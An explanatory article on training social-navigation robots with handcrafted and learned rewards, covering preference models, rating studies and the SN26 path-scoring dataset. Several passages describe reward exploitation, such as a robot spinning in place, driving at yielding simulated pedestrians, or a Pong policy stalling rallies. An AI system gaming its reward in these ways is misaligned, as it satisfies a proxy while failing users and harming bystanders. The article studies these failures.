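# Learned models of human preference and comfort as rewards for robots that move among people

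## How a reward trains a robot to move among people

In social navigation, a robot moves to a goal among people and is judged by how it treats them as well as by whether it arrives. Delivery robots on university campuses, guide robots in shopping malls and carts in hospitals all do this. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025), a survey of more than 100 papers, traces the field back to museum guide robots of the late 1990s. Researchers have not yet agreed on what "social" adds to "navigation". *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful attempt at a definition. It says that a socially navigating robot reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of the people around it is no worse than before, and perhaps better.

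A robot therefore must reach its destination, must not hit anyone, and should leave people at ease, but these goals conflict. In simulated tests reported in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026), the planner that gave people the most room stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 93.5% of its path, but it ran out of time in 18.5% of runs. A policy the team trained kept that distance for 90.1% of its path and ran out of time in 4% of runs.

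Which of these robots is better depends on the errand. Francis and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which politeness matters less than reaching the doctor. They list eight principles of social navigation, including safety, comfort, legibility (people can tell where the robot is going) and politeness. Seven can serve as objectives for the robot to optimise, and the eighth, fitness to the context, determines how much weight each of the others gets at a given moment.

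### Reinforcement learning in one corridor

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a number that scores each trial. A delivery robot in a hospital, for example, might need to travel down a corridor to a lift with a few people in the way. The state is the information the robot has at any instant. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which newer work still compares against, includes in the state everyone's position, velocity and size, plus the robot's own goal and preferred speed. It leaves out people's destinations because the robot cannot observe them.

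The robot then takes an action. In that paper the action was a choice among 80 velocities, five speeds in each of sixteen directions. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. A simulator moves everybody forward by a fraction of a second and hands back a new state and a reward, which is one number for that one step. Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards until the run ends, with later rewards counting for less:

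r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* set it so that, for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s, each second of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. A reward of 1 for reaching the lift is therefore worth 0.35 at the outset if the trip takes ten seconds and 0.23 if it takes fourteen, and this discounting is the robot's only incentive to arrive sooner.

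One common method trains a network to estimate the return that will follow from each state. The robot picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and estimated future return, and after each step the training program adjusts the earlier estimate to better match what happened next. The robot also sometimes acts at random, so that it tries actions it would not otherwise choose. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, it did this half the time at the start of training and one time in ten later on. Training took 10,000 runs and about ten hours on a desktop processor. Other methods adjust the policy directly, but they aim to increase the same return.

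*DRL-VO* (2023), which describes one such training method, gives the two usual reasons for training in simulation: the policy needs a great many iterations, and it has to try unsafe movements before it can learn to avoid them. Simulated pedestrians follow a motion formula and feel no comfort or discomfort around the robot, so the policy can learn to put people at ease only through the reward.

### The standard handcrafted reward

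Designers usually write that reward by hand. One formula has been in circulation for a decade:

| What happens during the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| The robot collides with a person (d below 0) | −0.25 |
| The smallest gap d to any person is under 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| The robot reaches its goal | +1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This reward goes back to *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by a different team, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), who wanted pairs of moving agents to avoid each other and reach their goals as fast as possible. Their paper prints the second line as −0.1 − d/2, which would make the penalty heavier as the gap widened. This is presumably a slip, and *Crowd-Robot Interaction* has the plus sign. Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) start from the same four values in *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing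 Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*. Van Der Meer and colleagues keep the shape and the 0.2 m threshold but double the penalty for hitting a person, scale the closeness penalty by the length of the time step, and add small terms that reward progress and discourage sharp turning. According to Kabir and Mysorewala, every work in their survey includes some version of a penalty for collisions, a reward for arrival and a penalty for uncomfortable distance.

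A robot that passes a person with a gap of 0.1 m gets a reward of −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05 for that step. The penalty grows to about 0.1 if the robot nearly touches the person, and is zero at gaps of 0.2 m or more. A robot that comes up fast from behind and passes at 0.25 m therefore gets no penalty, just as if it had passed at 3 m.

Because the penalty applies at every step, its total also depends on how long the robot stays close to a person. For example, if the robot and a standing person are both discs of 0.3 m radius and each step lasts 0.25 s, the robot might drive straight past with a gap of 0.1 m at the closest point. At 1 m/s, the gap is under 0.2 m for parts of five steps, and the penalty totals about 0.14. At half that speed, the gap is under 0.2 m for parts of seven steps, and the total nearly doubles to about 0.26. This is slightly more than the collision penalty, although a collision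 also ends the run and forfeits the reward for arriving.

Now suppose that the corridor has no wider gap, and that the person will move away if the robot waits four seconds. Squeezing past would happen five seconds into a ten-second trip, so discounting reduces its penalty from 0.14 to about 0.09. Waiting would delay arrival from ten seconds to fourteen, which lowers the return by 0.12. A policy that maximises the return will therefore squeeze past.

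None of this is a flaw in the learning algorithm. The 2016 team expected their trained agents to settle about 0.2 m apart, and when a half-trained network kept more than 0.4 m, they called it "too much slack". But a policy trained with a 0.2 m threshold can keep farther away. The one that Van Der Meer and colleagues trained stayed more than 0.5 m from people for nine-tenths of its path, probably in part because the simulated people could not see the robot during training, so it had to do all the avoiding. Their score for social behaviour uses a threshold of 0.5 m, as does the discomfort count that Zhou and colleagues describe. Both teams therefore count a robot as too close at some distances where their closeness penalty is zero.

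### Personal space, and what the formula omits

Researchers have long studied how much room people want. The anthropologist Edward Hall divided the space around a person into zones: an intimate one out to about 0.45 m, a personal one out to about 1.2 m, and social and public zones beyond. He took them to be circular, but later researchers found egg-shaped, elliptical or lopsided ones, and the distances vary with culture. *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the distances carry over to robots by having people walk past one. In the first experiment, 32 participants passed a slow humanoid robot at nine distances and scored their comfort out of 7. The average rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm, levelling off only from about 90 cm. These distances are measured between centres. By the paper's conversion, 80 cm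 between centres leaves a gap of about 36 cm, so comfort was still improving well outside the 0.2 m line.

A second experiment, with an industrial robot and 21 usable participants, varied speed and direction. Comfort fell as the robot drove faster. Participants rated their comfort at 4.55 on average when the robot overtook them and 5.51 when it passed them head-on. Part of that difference is due to speed, since the robot overtook only at its two highest settings, but overtaking scored lower throughout. Participants walked a fixed line and the robot never gave way, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to other settings, but the direction of the effects is harder to dismiss. Speed and approach from behind both matter to people, and neither appears in the standard formula. The formula does penalize time spent near a person, so it penalizes a slow pass more than a fast one.

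Other omissions are evident from the formula itself. If the robot is narrow enough, it can drive between two people talking a metre and a half apart without penalty. The formula also has no term for urgency, so a robot carrying an emergency drug gets the same reward for the same path as one carrying mail. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon, 2026) describes the general problem that a robot can avoid every collision and still move in ways that people find inappropriate.

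Optimisation makes such gaps worse, because a policy under training will find whatever behaviour scores well, even if no designer intended it. Wang, Wang and Min (2022), in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, call this reward exploitation. Their example is a robot that keeps turning through 180 degrees to avoid colliding with people or coming invasively close to them, which earns a high reward but looks unnatural and makes people less comfortable. A policy can also exploit the simulator. If simulated pedestrians step aside for the robot, it can save time by driving straight at them. For this reason, *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) describes tests with simulated people who do not react to the robot.

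A designer can add terms to a handcrafted reward. The works that Kabir and Mysorewala survey include penalties for splitting up a group, moving against the flow of pedestrians and crossing the space between people who are interacting. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) includes a closeness penalty that grows with the robot's speed and a reward for yielding. Such terms improve the reward, and anyone can still read it and see what the robot is rewarded for, which is a great advantage of handcrafting. But the designer has to weight each new term against all the others. If the right weights differ between a daycare centre and an office, as Francis and colleagues suggest, the designer has to choose them again for each place.

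### Demonstrations and judgements

People can supply the missing knowledge in two ways. The first is to show the robot what to do. In the simplest version, a network learns to copy recorded movements, either of pedestrians or of a robot under a person's control. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been nearly optimal and then trains a policy on that reward, so the designer doesn't have to write a formula for good manners.

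Wang and colleagues point out that good demonstrations are expensive, and that a policy trained on recordings without collisions or other failures may learn to value comfort but learn nothing about danger. Recordings of ordinary pedestrians are cheaper, but *Learning Strategies For Successful Crowd Navigation* (2024) questions whether a person walking among people is an adequate model for a robot. People may well keep a different distance from a wheeled robot than from each other, and recordings of human crowds would not show the difference.

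People can judge the robot's movement instead of demonstrating how it should move. They might give a rating, which is a score for one scene or path, or make a pairwise comparison by choosing the better of two stretches of movement. Judging takes less skill than demonstrating, since most people can recognise when a robot passes someone rudely, even if they can't steer one well. People can also mark down bad behaviour that no demonstrator would have performed, such as a near miss.

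It matters who judges the robot. The user is the person the robot works for, such as the doctor waiting for the drug. A bystander shares the space but isn't the robot's user, like the visitor it squeezes past on the way. A rater is someone whose judgements train or test a model, often after only watching a recording. These roles can overlap. The participants in the passing experiments walked beside the robot and then scored it, so they were both bystanders and raters. In the standard formula, the +1 for arriving reflects the user's interests, while the penalties are the designer's guess at what bystanders would mind. Replacing that guess with raters' opinions helps bystanders only to the extent that raters and bystanders agree.

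The proposal is to replace some or all of the designer's values in the table above with the output of a comfort model, which predicts how comfortable, satisfied or approving a person would be. A model trained on human judgements is called a reward model when its output serves as the reward. It can replace the whole table, or only the line about distance, leaving the designer's values for collisions and arrival in place. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained on human ratings of robot paths and intended both for comparing robots and for optimising their policies. Wang and colleagues expect a reward learned from human preferences to end reward exploitation, but it may not, because training still favours whatever movements the model scores highest, and these may be unlike any that the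 raters saw.

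## How human judgements become a reward

A rater who watches two recordings of a robot and picks the better one gives a single answer about a second or two of movement. Training the robot requires a reward at every step, including steps no rater saw. A reward model supplies it. This model is usually a neural network that takes in the state and the robot's action and returns a number. The network's own training adjusts it until its numbers fit the raters' choices.

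### From a choice to a number

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the method that most later work follows. Raters compared one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and video games. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents the 2017 formulas as the standard framework.

Suppose that clip 1 shows a hospital robot waiting for a visitor to leave a narrow stretch of corridor, and clip 2 shows it squeezing past. Each clip lasts one second, or four steps. The reward model gives the steps of clip 1 a reward of 0.3 each, and the steps of clip 2 rewards of 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and 0.3. The sums are R₁ = 1.2 and R₂ = 0.4. The probability that a rater prefers clip 1 is then

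P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Here that is 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or 69%. Dividing top and bottom by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))), which is the logistic function of the difference between the sums. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. This formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

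Wang and colleagues print a different denominator in their navigation paper, the exponential of the sum of all rewards in both clips. The fraction would then reduce to exp(−R₂), which does not depend on clip 1 and exceeds 1 whenever R₂ is negative. This is presumably a slip, since they say they follow the earlier framework.

To fit the model, the training program compares each predicted probability with the rater's answer using the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln P if the rater chose clip 1 and −ln(1 − P) if the rater chose clip 2. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the rater prefers the robot that waits and 1.17 if the rater prefers the one that squeezes past. The program then changes the network to reduce the loss. An answer favouring the robot that waits widens the gap between the two reward sums in proportion to 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and an answer favouring the other robot narrows it in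 proportion to 0.69. If 69% of raters prefer waiting, these changes cancel on average and the rewards stop changing. A rater can also call the clips equally good, which counts as half a vote for each.

No rater said which steps of clip 2 were bad, so the program lowers the rewards of all four. But the network computes each reward from the state and the action, so steps that appear mostly in losing clips end up with lower rewards than steps that appear in both winning and losing clips. With enough comparisons, the middle two steps of clip 2 end up with lower rewards than the other two.

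People also make careless mistakes, and the logistic formula treats a mistake about an obvious pair as strong evidence. If the two clips' reward sums differ by 6, one wrong click adds about 6 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, which keeps the loss from any single answer below about 3. The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available.

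### Rankings and ratings

A person, or a program working from a person's answers, can also put several options in order. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. If three possible movements have scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the chance of ranking them in that order is

exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.4) + exp(0)) × exp(0.4) / (exp(0.4) + exp(0))

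The probability of this order is 0.57 × 0.60, or 34%, compared with 17% if every order were equally likely. The loss is again the negative logarithm of this probability. With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

*HALO* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss to train a reward model that scores velocity commands from the robot's camera image. Annotators answered five yes-or-no questions about each scene, such as whether the robot could turn left. A formula then ranked 25 commands by their closeness to a reference command, adjusted for the answers. Each ranking replaces 300 pairwise comparisons, but most of its detail comes from the formula, so the reward is partly handcrafted.

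Ratings can be used more directly, by training a model to predict the score itself, which is called regression. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues had people score robot paths on a slider from 0 to 1 and trained a network to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the score. Minimising squared error pulls the prediction towards the average score. If half the raters give a path 0.2 and half give it 0.8, the best prediction is 0.5, even though no rater gave that score.

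Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that a rater comparing two bad clips can at most call them equal, which is also the right answer for two good ones. Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" separate these cases. The paper's method uses such ratings but keeps only their order. In training, the program takes one path from each class, ranks the paths by predicted return and penalises the mean squared gap between each path's rank and its class. If the model ranks the good path first but swaps the other two, the loss is (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.67. The earlier method in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets numerical boundaries between the classes and pulls each path's predicted return towards the middle of its class, so it discards differences between one "good" path and another.

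Researchers have not settled whether scores or comparisons train a better reward model. To exclude human error, Christiano and colleagues trained one model on the true total score of each clip and another only on comparisons of those scores. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the scores varied widely in scale, but neither was consistently better on video games.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

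Human comparisons cannot fully determine the reward, however many are collected. For example, adding 0.05 to the reward of every step raises the total for each four-step clip by 0.2. The difference between any two clips' totals stays the same, and so does every predicted probability, so the comparisons fit both versions of the reward equally well.

However, the policy may change completely. Suppose the robot can reach the lift by a direct trip of 40 steps or a slow one of 56, and each step has a reward of −0.02. Without discounting, the direct trip totals −0.8 and the slow one −1.12, so the robot takes the direct trip. Adding 0.05 to each step's reward changes the totals to 1.2 and 1.68, so the robot takes the slow trip. Knox and colleagues give the extreme case, in which changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 makes the best policy avoid its goal.

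A shift in the other direction could be dangerous. Suppose the designer keeps the handcrafted +1 for arriving and −0.25 for a collision, either of which ends the run, and the learned part happens to settle at −0.1 per step. A 40-step trip to the lift then totals −3, while hitting somebody after eight steps totals −1.05, so the policy that collides earns the higher return.

The problem disappears if every run has the same length, because the constant then adds the same amount to each. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks for a related reason, that an ending can reveal what the task is. They also rescaled the learned rewards to average zero. Equal lengths are harder to arrange for a robot that stops when it arrives. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, describe a repair that adds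 steps with a reward fixed at zero to clips that reach an ending. A clip with two real steps and two added ones gains only 0.1 from the addition above, while an ordinary four-step clip gains 0.2, so comparisons between them now provide information about the constant. In small simulated tasks with early endings, the 2022 paper found that the standard method performed catastrophically without such a repair.

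Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that unlimited comparisons between stretches of any length, including comparisons of a single step with an empty stretch, would determine the reward of every step that can occur. If people compare only whole runs from the start, the data still allow potential shaping, which gives each state a value and adds to each step's reward the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one. Over a run these additions cancel except at the two ends, so the best policy stays the same. Both results assume that raters err exactly as the logistic formula predicts.

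Raters' errors are useful because they show how much better one option is than another. If raters never err, their answers show only the order of the options. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a gamble, which can be adapted to a robot that can either cut through a crowd or go around it. Cutting through is equally likely to save time or hit someone, and going around is worth 0. If a collision is worth −10, the robot should cut through when the time saved is worth +11, but not when it is worth +9. Raters who always prefer a quick passage to a detour, and a detour to a collision, give identical answers in both cases. Comparisons therefore give the least information about how heavily to weigh the events that matter most, because raters agree on them unanimously.

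Even unlimited data from a simulator cannot determine the reward for events that cannot happen in it. If simulated pedestrians never stop suddenly or reach out to touch the robot, the network can only extrapolate a reward for how the robot responds to a real person who does.

### When the score covers a whole path

A model trained on comparisons of short clips gives a reward for each step, because it scores a clip by adding up the rewards of its steps. A model trained on ratings of whole paths may give only one number, after the robot has arrived. People still have good reason to rate whole paths. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) observes that a person asked to score every moment of a car's driving might refuse.

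The simplest way to use a path score is to give it as the reward at the last step, with zero reward at every earlier step. Language-model training usually treats the score for a whole answer this way, as *RED* (2024) describes. But a path score of 0.45 does not show whether the robot lost marks in the doorway or at the lift. A late reward gives a weak, noisy signal about early decisions, which *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) calls a long-standing obstacle. Standard methods also assume that the current state and action are enough to predict the reward. This assumption fails when two robots stand at the lift in the same state but receive different final rewards because one waited for the visitor and the other shoved past.

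A program can instead divide a path's score among its steps. If it divides the score equally among 40 steps, each gets a fortieth, so within a single path, a step in which the robot shoves someone gets the same reward as the courteous steps around it. Over many paths, shoves get a lower average reward than courteous steps because they appear mostly in paths with low scores.

Another approach is to look for step rewards whose sum on each path matches its score as closely as possible, by minimising

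(score − sum of step rewards)²

averaged over all paths. Efroni and colleagues show that this can recover the true step rewards if the score really is such a sum. That is reasonable for travel time but doubtful for manners. If a person marks a path by its worst moment, a second near miss costs nothing extra, and no set of step rewards will add up correctly. There are also far more steps than scores. The paths that Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues used for testing last about 14 seconds on average, which at four steps per second means one score for nearly 60 steps. Many sets of step rewards then fit equally well, and some are useless for training. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, reduce the choice by estimating each path's score from a random handful of its steps, which favours rewards that vary little along the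 path. With one step in the handful, their method becomes uniform spreading, and with all the steps it becomes the plain sum.

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, use a model that predicts the final score at every step, and reward each change in the prediction. Suppose the prediction is 0.60 at the start, 0.62 as the robot nears a visitor, 0.35 after it squeezes past and 0.45 at the lift. The rewards are 0.02, −0.27 and 0.10, so the penalty falls on the step where the robot squeezed past. They add up to −0.15, the final prediction minus the first, whatever the predictions in between. The team proves that redistributing a score in this way leaves the best policies unchanged if the total for each path stays the same. The proof assumes no discounting. With discounting, an early gain outweighs an equal later loss, so a policy could collect extra reward by raising the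 prediction early, even if it fell again later.

The rating model from Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues would need changes before anyone could use it this way. They trained only its output at the end of the path, so its earlier outputs were not trained to predict the final score. One of its inputs is also how far through the path the current step is, which a robot cannot know exactly until it arrives.

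### What a learned reward is supposed to gain

One of four arguments for learning a reward from people's judgements is that they cover what designers cannot write down. It is unclear how anyone would write a reward for a backflip, but Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Good manners may be similar. If so, a learned reward can penalise faults that no designer listed, but only if the model's inputs reveal them. Wang and colleagues describe each person to the robot by position and angle, so raters' dislike of a robot interrupting a phone call could affect the reward only through where the caller stands and faces.

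Researchers could test this claim by training one policy on a learned reward and another on the best handcrafted reward available. The claim would be confirmed if people who share a space with both robots preferred the one trained on the learned reward, especially in situations that the handcrafted formula omits. It would fail if a few handcrafted terms, with weights fitted to the same judgements, predicted new judgements as well as the learned model. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues report a correlation of 0.80 between their model and raters' scores, while no single handcrafted measure exceeded about 0.42. That is encouraging, but a weighted combination of those measures would have been a stronger baseline, particularly since the network receives many of them as inputs.

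Judgements can also depend on context. Raters told that the robot is fetching a fire extinguisher can excuse a pass that they would score lower in an office, and one model can learn both standards. If this is right, then when the errand changes, raters will score an identical path differently, the model will predict that change for errands absent from its training data, and a policy trained on the model will move differently. If a model predicted the scores just as well without the errand as an input, that would count against the claim. The evidence so far is mixed. The model from Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues scores slow paths close to zero in the fire scenario, but removing its inputs for urgency and preferred speed raised its average error only from 0.160 to 0.162.

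A learned reward is also supposed to be easy to update. When people notice a new fault, they add judgements and retrain the model instead of inventing a new term and rebalancing the others. Wang and colleagues update the reward during training, recalculating it for every stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Updating is easier only if a batch of judgements about one fault, such as cutting across people's paths, makes that fault rarer without bringing back old ones, and takes less work than editing a formula. If each correction disturbed acceptable behaviour, a handcrafted reward would be easier to maintain, since a designer can at least see which term has changed.

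A policy can exploit a learned reward model too, because the model is itself a formula, only larger and harder to read than a written one. Wang and colleagues expect learning to end reward exploitation by removing the formula that policies exploit, but the claim is stronger if it relies on continued judging. When a policy exploits a flaw in the model, it behaves strangely, raters mark that behaviour down in the next batch, and their judgements correct the flaw. A written rule such as the 0.2 m threshold stays open to exploitation until a designer notices.

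Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of stopping the judging early, using simulated answers based on the true score. On the video game Pong, a policy trained with a reward model built only from early comparisons sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so its rallies repeated endlessly. The claim therefore cannot hold for a model trained once and then frozen. The decisive test for a model that people keep correcting is to collect new judgements of the policy at intervals during training. The correction is working if those judgements improve along with the predicted reward. If the predicted reward rises while the judgements stall or get worse, the policy is exploiting the model.

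## Rating studies: predicting what observers think of a robot's path

A learned reward works only as well as it predicts what people think. Rating studies test these predictions directly. Raters score a collection of scenes or paths, a model learns from most of the scores, and researchers compare its output with the scores they held back. One series of studies began in 2019 with drawings of a motionless robot, then moved on to short clips and later to whole paths. Luis Manso of Aston University and Pilar Bachiller-Burgos of the University of Extremadura worked on all of them.

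### Still scenes

For *SocNav1*, Manso, Núñez and colleagues (2019) generated random rooms and drew each one from above, with the robot in the centre and people and objects around it. Parallel lines joined people to whoever they were talking to or whatever object they were using. Twelve raters used a slider to score each scene from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (perfect), based on how much the robot disturbed the people in the room. They gave 9,280 scores, about 60% of which came from three raters.

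The team used drawings so that they could include collisions, which nobody could ethically stage, and ask about robots in particular, which recordings of human crowds do not allow. Manso and colleagues acknowledge that the scores describe how raters think they would feel, which may differ from how they would feel in the room. The panel was also narrow. Three raters were researchers on the project and the rest were computer science students, all living in Spain. Francis and colleagues mention reports from industry that robot researchers and newcomers judge the same robot differently.

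The usual measure of agreement between raters is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. A weighted version gives partial credit when two ratings are close but not identical. Three raters who scored the same 522 scenes agreed with each other at 0.61 to 0.71. When they scored 200 scenes a second time, they agreed with their own earlier answers at only 0.76 to 0.84, so some of the disagreement between raters was probably due to each rater's own inconsistency.

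Some of the raters' agreement came from their instructions. The team invited raters to express their own feelings but also gave them guidelines: a robot disturbs people more the closer it gets, a collision scores 0, driving into the space between two people who are interacting scores at most 20, and closeness is more acceptable in a crowded room. A model trained on these scores therefore learns the team's guidelines along with the raters' opinions.

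Manso, Jorvekar and colleagues (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks for Human-aware Social Navigation*, trained the first such model, SNGNN. An ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, but the number of people varies from room to room. A graph neural network can take any number of linked nodes. In SNGNN, each person, object, wall and interaction is a node, described by numbers such as its distance and direction from the robot. Each layer of the network updates every node's numbers using those of the nodes linked to it. After a few layers, the robot's node contains information from the whole room, and the program reads the predicted score from that node. A designer can add a social cue by adding a node or a number and retraining the network.

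On test scenes, the model's mean squared error was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical miss of 18 points out of 100. Four people who scored a second set of scenes had an error of 0.022, or 15 points. The model's error on that second set was lower, at 0.017, but the team had chosen it from 5,000 training runs because it did best on those scenes. An existing handcrafted model of personal space missed by 36 points on the test scenes, but it ignored walls and was not designed to predict such scores.

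### Short moments

A still drawing cannot show whether the robot is approaching or leaving. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021) therefore showed six raters four-second simulated clips. The first three seconds were shaded to mark them as context, and raters scored only the last second. They gave one score for whether the robot disturbed anybody and another for whether it both avoided disturbing people and moved efficiently towards its goal. The resulting dataset, SocNav2, has 13,406 scored clips.

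The team quadrupled this number by mirroring each clip and by turning the robot around while reversing its speed. The second step assumes people mind a robot driving backwards as much as one driving forwards, which is doubtful for any robot with a recognisable front.

Agreement varied more than it had for the drawings. On the question about disturbance, three of the four raters the team compared agreed with each other at 0.75 to 0.85, while the fourth agreed with them at only 0.56 to 0.63. The fourth rater's repeated answers matched at 0.81, so this person held a consistently different opinion and was not answering carelessly.

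The second version of SNGNN had a mean squared error of 0.035 on this data, compared with 0.037 for the raters. The comparison is a little unfair to the model because the team measured each rater's error from the average of eight scores, two of which were the rater's own, but measured the model's error from single scores, which are noisier. The same six people supplied both the training and test scores, so the result shows only that the model can predict these six people's scores with near-human accuracy.

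To see what the model had learned, Bachiller and colleagues moved the robot to every position in a room and mapped the predicted scores. The area of low scores around each person shrank when the room was crowded, but the guidelines had told raters to excuse closeness in crowds. The area was also roughly round for people standing still but stretched forward for people who were walking, which is more interesting because none of the published guidelines mentions it. Raters apparently felt that a robot should keep out of a walking person's way, and the model learned this from their scores.

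SNGNN scores every moment, so it can supply a reward at every step. Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot this way in *SocNavGym*.

### Scoring a whole path

A robot that stops in front of someone, backs off and tries again may look acceptable at each moment but exasperating overall. Francis and colleagues separate metrics that score each step from metrics that score the whole task. They advise using a step score as a reward only if its total reflects how well the task went, which they say it generally doesn't. A whole-task score can be the better reward even though it comes only at the end of the task. When they wrote, no learned metric of this kind existed.

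Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues built a dataset of robot paths called SN26. They gathered 4,427 paths, of which only 182 came from real robots. They recorded 109 of those in a furnished room at Aston with one to six people in it, and took the other 73 from an existing collection. The remaining 4,245 came from simulators, where a person, a planner or a trained policy controlled the robot. The team included bad driving so that a model would have examples of low scores to learn from. In every path the robot was travelling to a destination, in an area between 6 and 10 m on a side. The team left guiding or following a person for later versions. They expanded the dataset to 7,472 paths by adding versions with some or all of the walls deleted.

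Raters watched an overhead video of each path, shown next to a randomly chosen description of the robot's errand. They gave their ratings on a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", with "fair" in the middle.

The team kept the scores of 22 of the 49 people who took part. Each survey contained 15 control questions, five of which appeared twice. The team excluded 15 people who had not answered all of the control questions. The remaining 34 had to pass two tests. A rater's repeated answers had to match each other with a kappa of at least 0.1, and the rater's control answers had to match the average answers with a kappa of at least 0.2. The average included only raters whose repeated answers matched with a kappa above 0.4. Eight people failed the first test and six failed the second. Since 22 remained, two people presumably failed both.

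These thresholds are low, and most of the raters who missed them may have been clicking carelessly. But the second test does not distinguish careless raters from those who consistently disagree with everyone else, so the filter may also have removed some minority opinions, which would make the remaining scores easier to predict. The filter left 4,402 scores, fewer than the number of paths, so most paths have at most one score.

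### How SN26 turns a path and an errand into a score

SN26 is a recurrent network, which processes the path one step at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, at each step. After the last step, a small second network converts this memory into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs at each step include the robot's position, speed and acceleration relative to the goal, its distance from the nearest person, object and wall, the number of people within 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m, and whether it has hit anything.

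The errand is described in a sentence, so it has to be turned into numbers before it enters the model. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues gave each sentence to a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had it rate the errand from 0 to 100, relative to other tasks, on ten qualities. These included urgency, risk, the distance the robot should keep from people, and how justified bumping into a person would be. They tried five language models and kept the one whose answers gave the lowest prediction error.

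SN26 receives only these ten numbers, so two errands with the same numbers get the same score, even if a rater would see an obvious difference between them.

### How accurate the predictions are

The team tested SN26 on 211 paths held out of training, along with all their variants. The table compares SN26's scores and a selection of handcrafted measures with raters' scores. The linear correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and the rank correlation measures only how closely the order of the paths matches the raters' order.

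| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| SN26 | 0.797 | 0.684 |
| Most people within 0.4 m at any moment | −0.415 | −0.420 |
| Collisions with people | −0.385 | −0.374 |
| Robot reached its goal | 0.366 | 0.280 |
| Share of the path spent within 0.4 m of someone | −0.316 | −0.422 |
| Total turning | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Smallest distance to a person | 0.009 | 0.397 |

SN26's lead over the best single handcrafted measure is smaller in rank correlation than in linear correlation. Linear correlation understates how well simple measures track the scores. In the last row, the smallest distance to a person has almost no linear correlation with the scores but a moderate rank correlation, probably because an extra 20 cm matters a great deal when the robot is close and not at all when it is across the room. A formula with a threshold or a curve would capture some of that effect.

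The team also retrained SN26 with groups of inputs removed. Removing the inputs for collisions, for intruding on people's space or for reaching the goal raised the mean absolute error from 0.160 to about 0.19, more than removing any other group did. SN26 therefore depends most on events that the standard handcrafted reward already covers. Once a policy has learned to reach the goal without hitting anyone, the reward has to distinguish between decent paths, and a correlation calculated over good and terrible paths together may be little evidence of how well SN26 does this. Recalculating the correlation over only the successful, collision-free paths would be a simple check.

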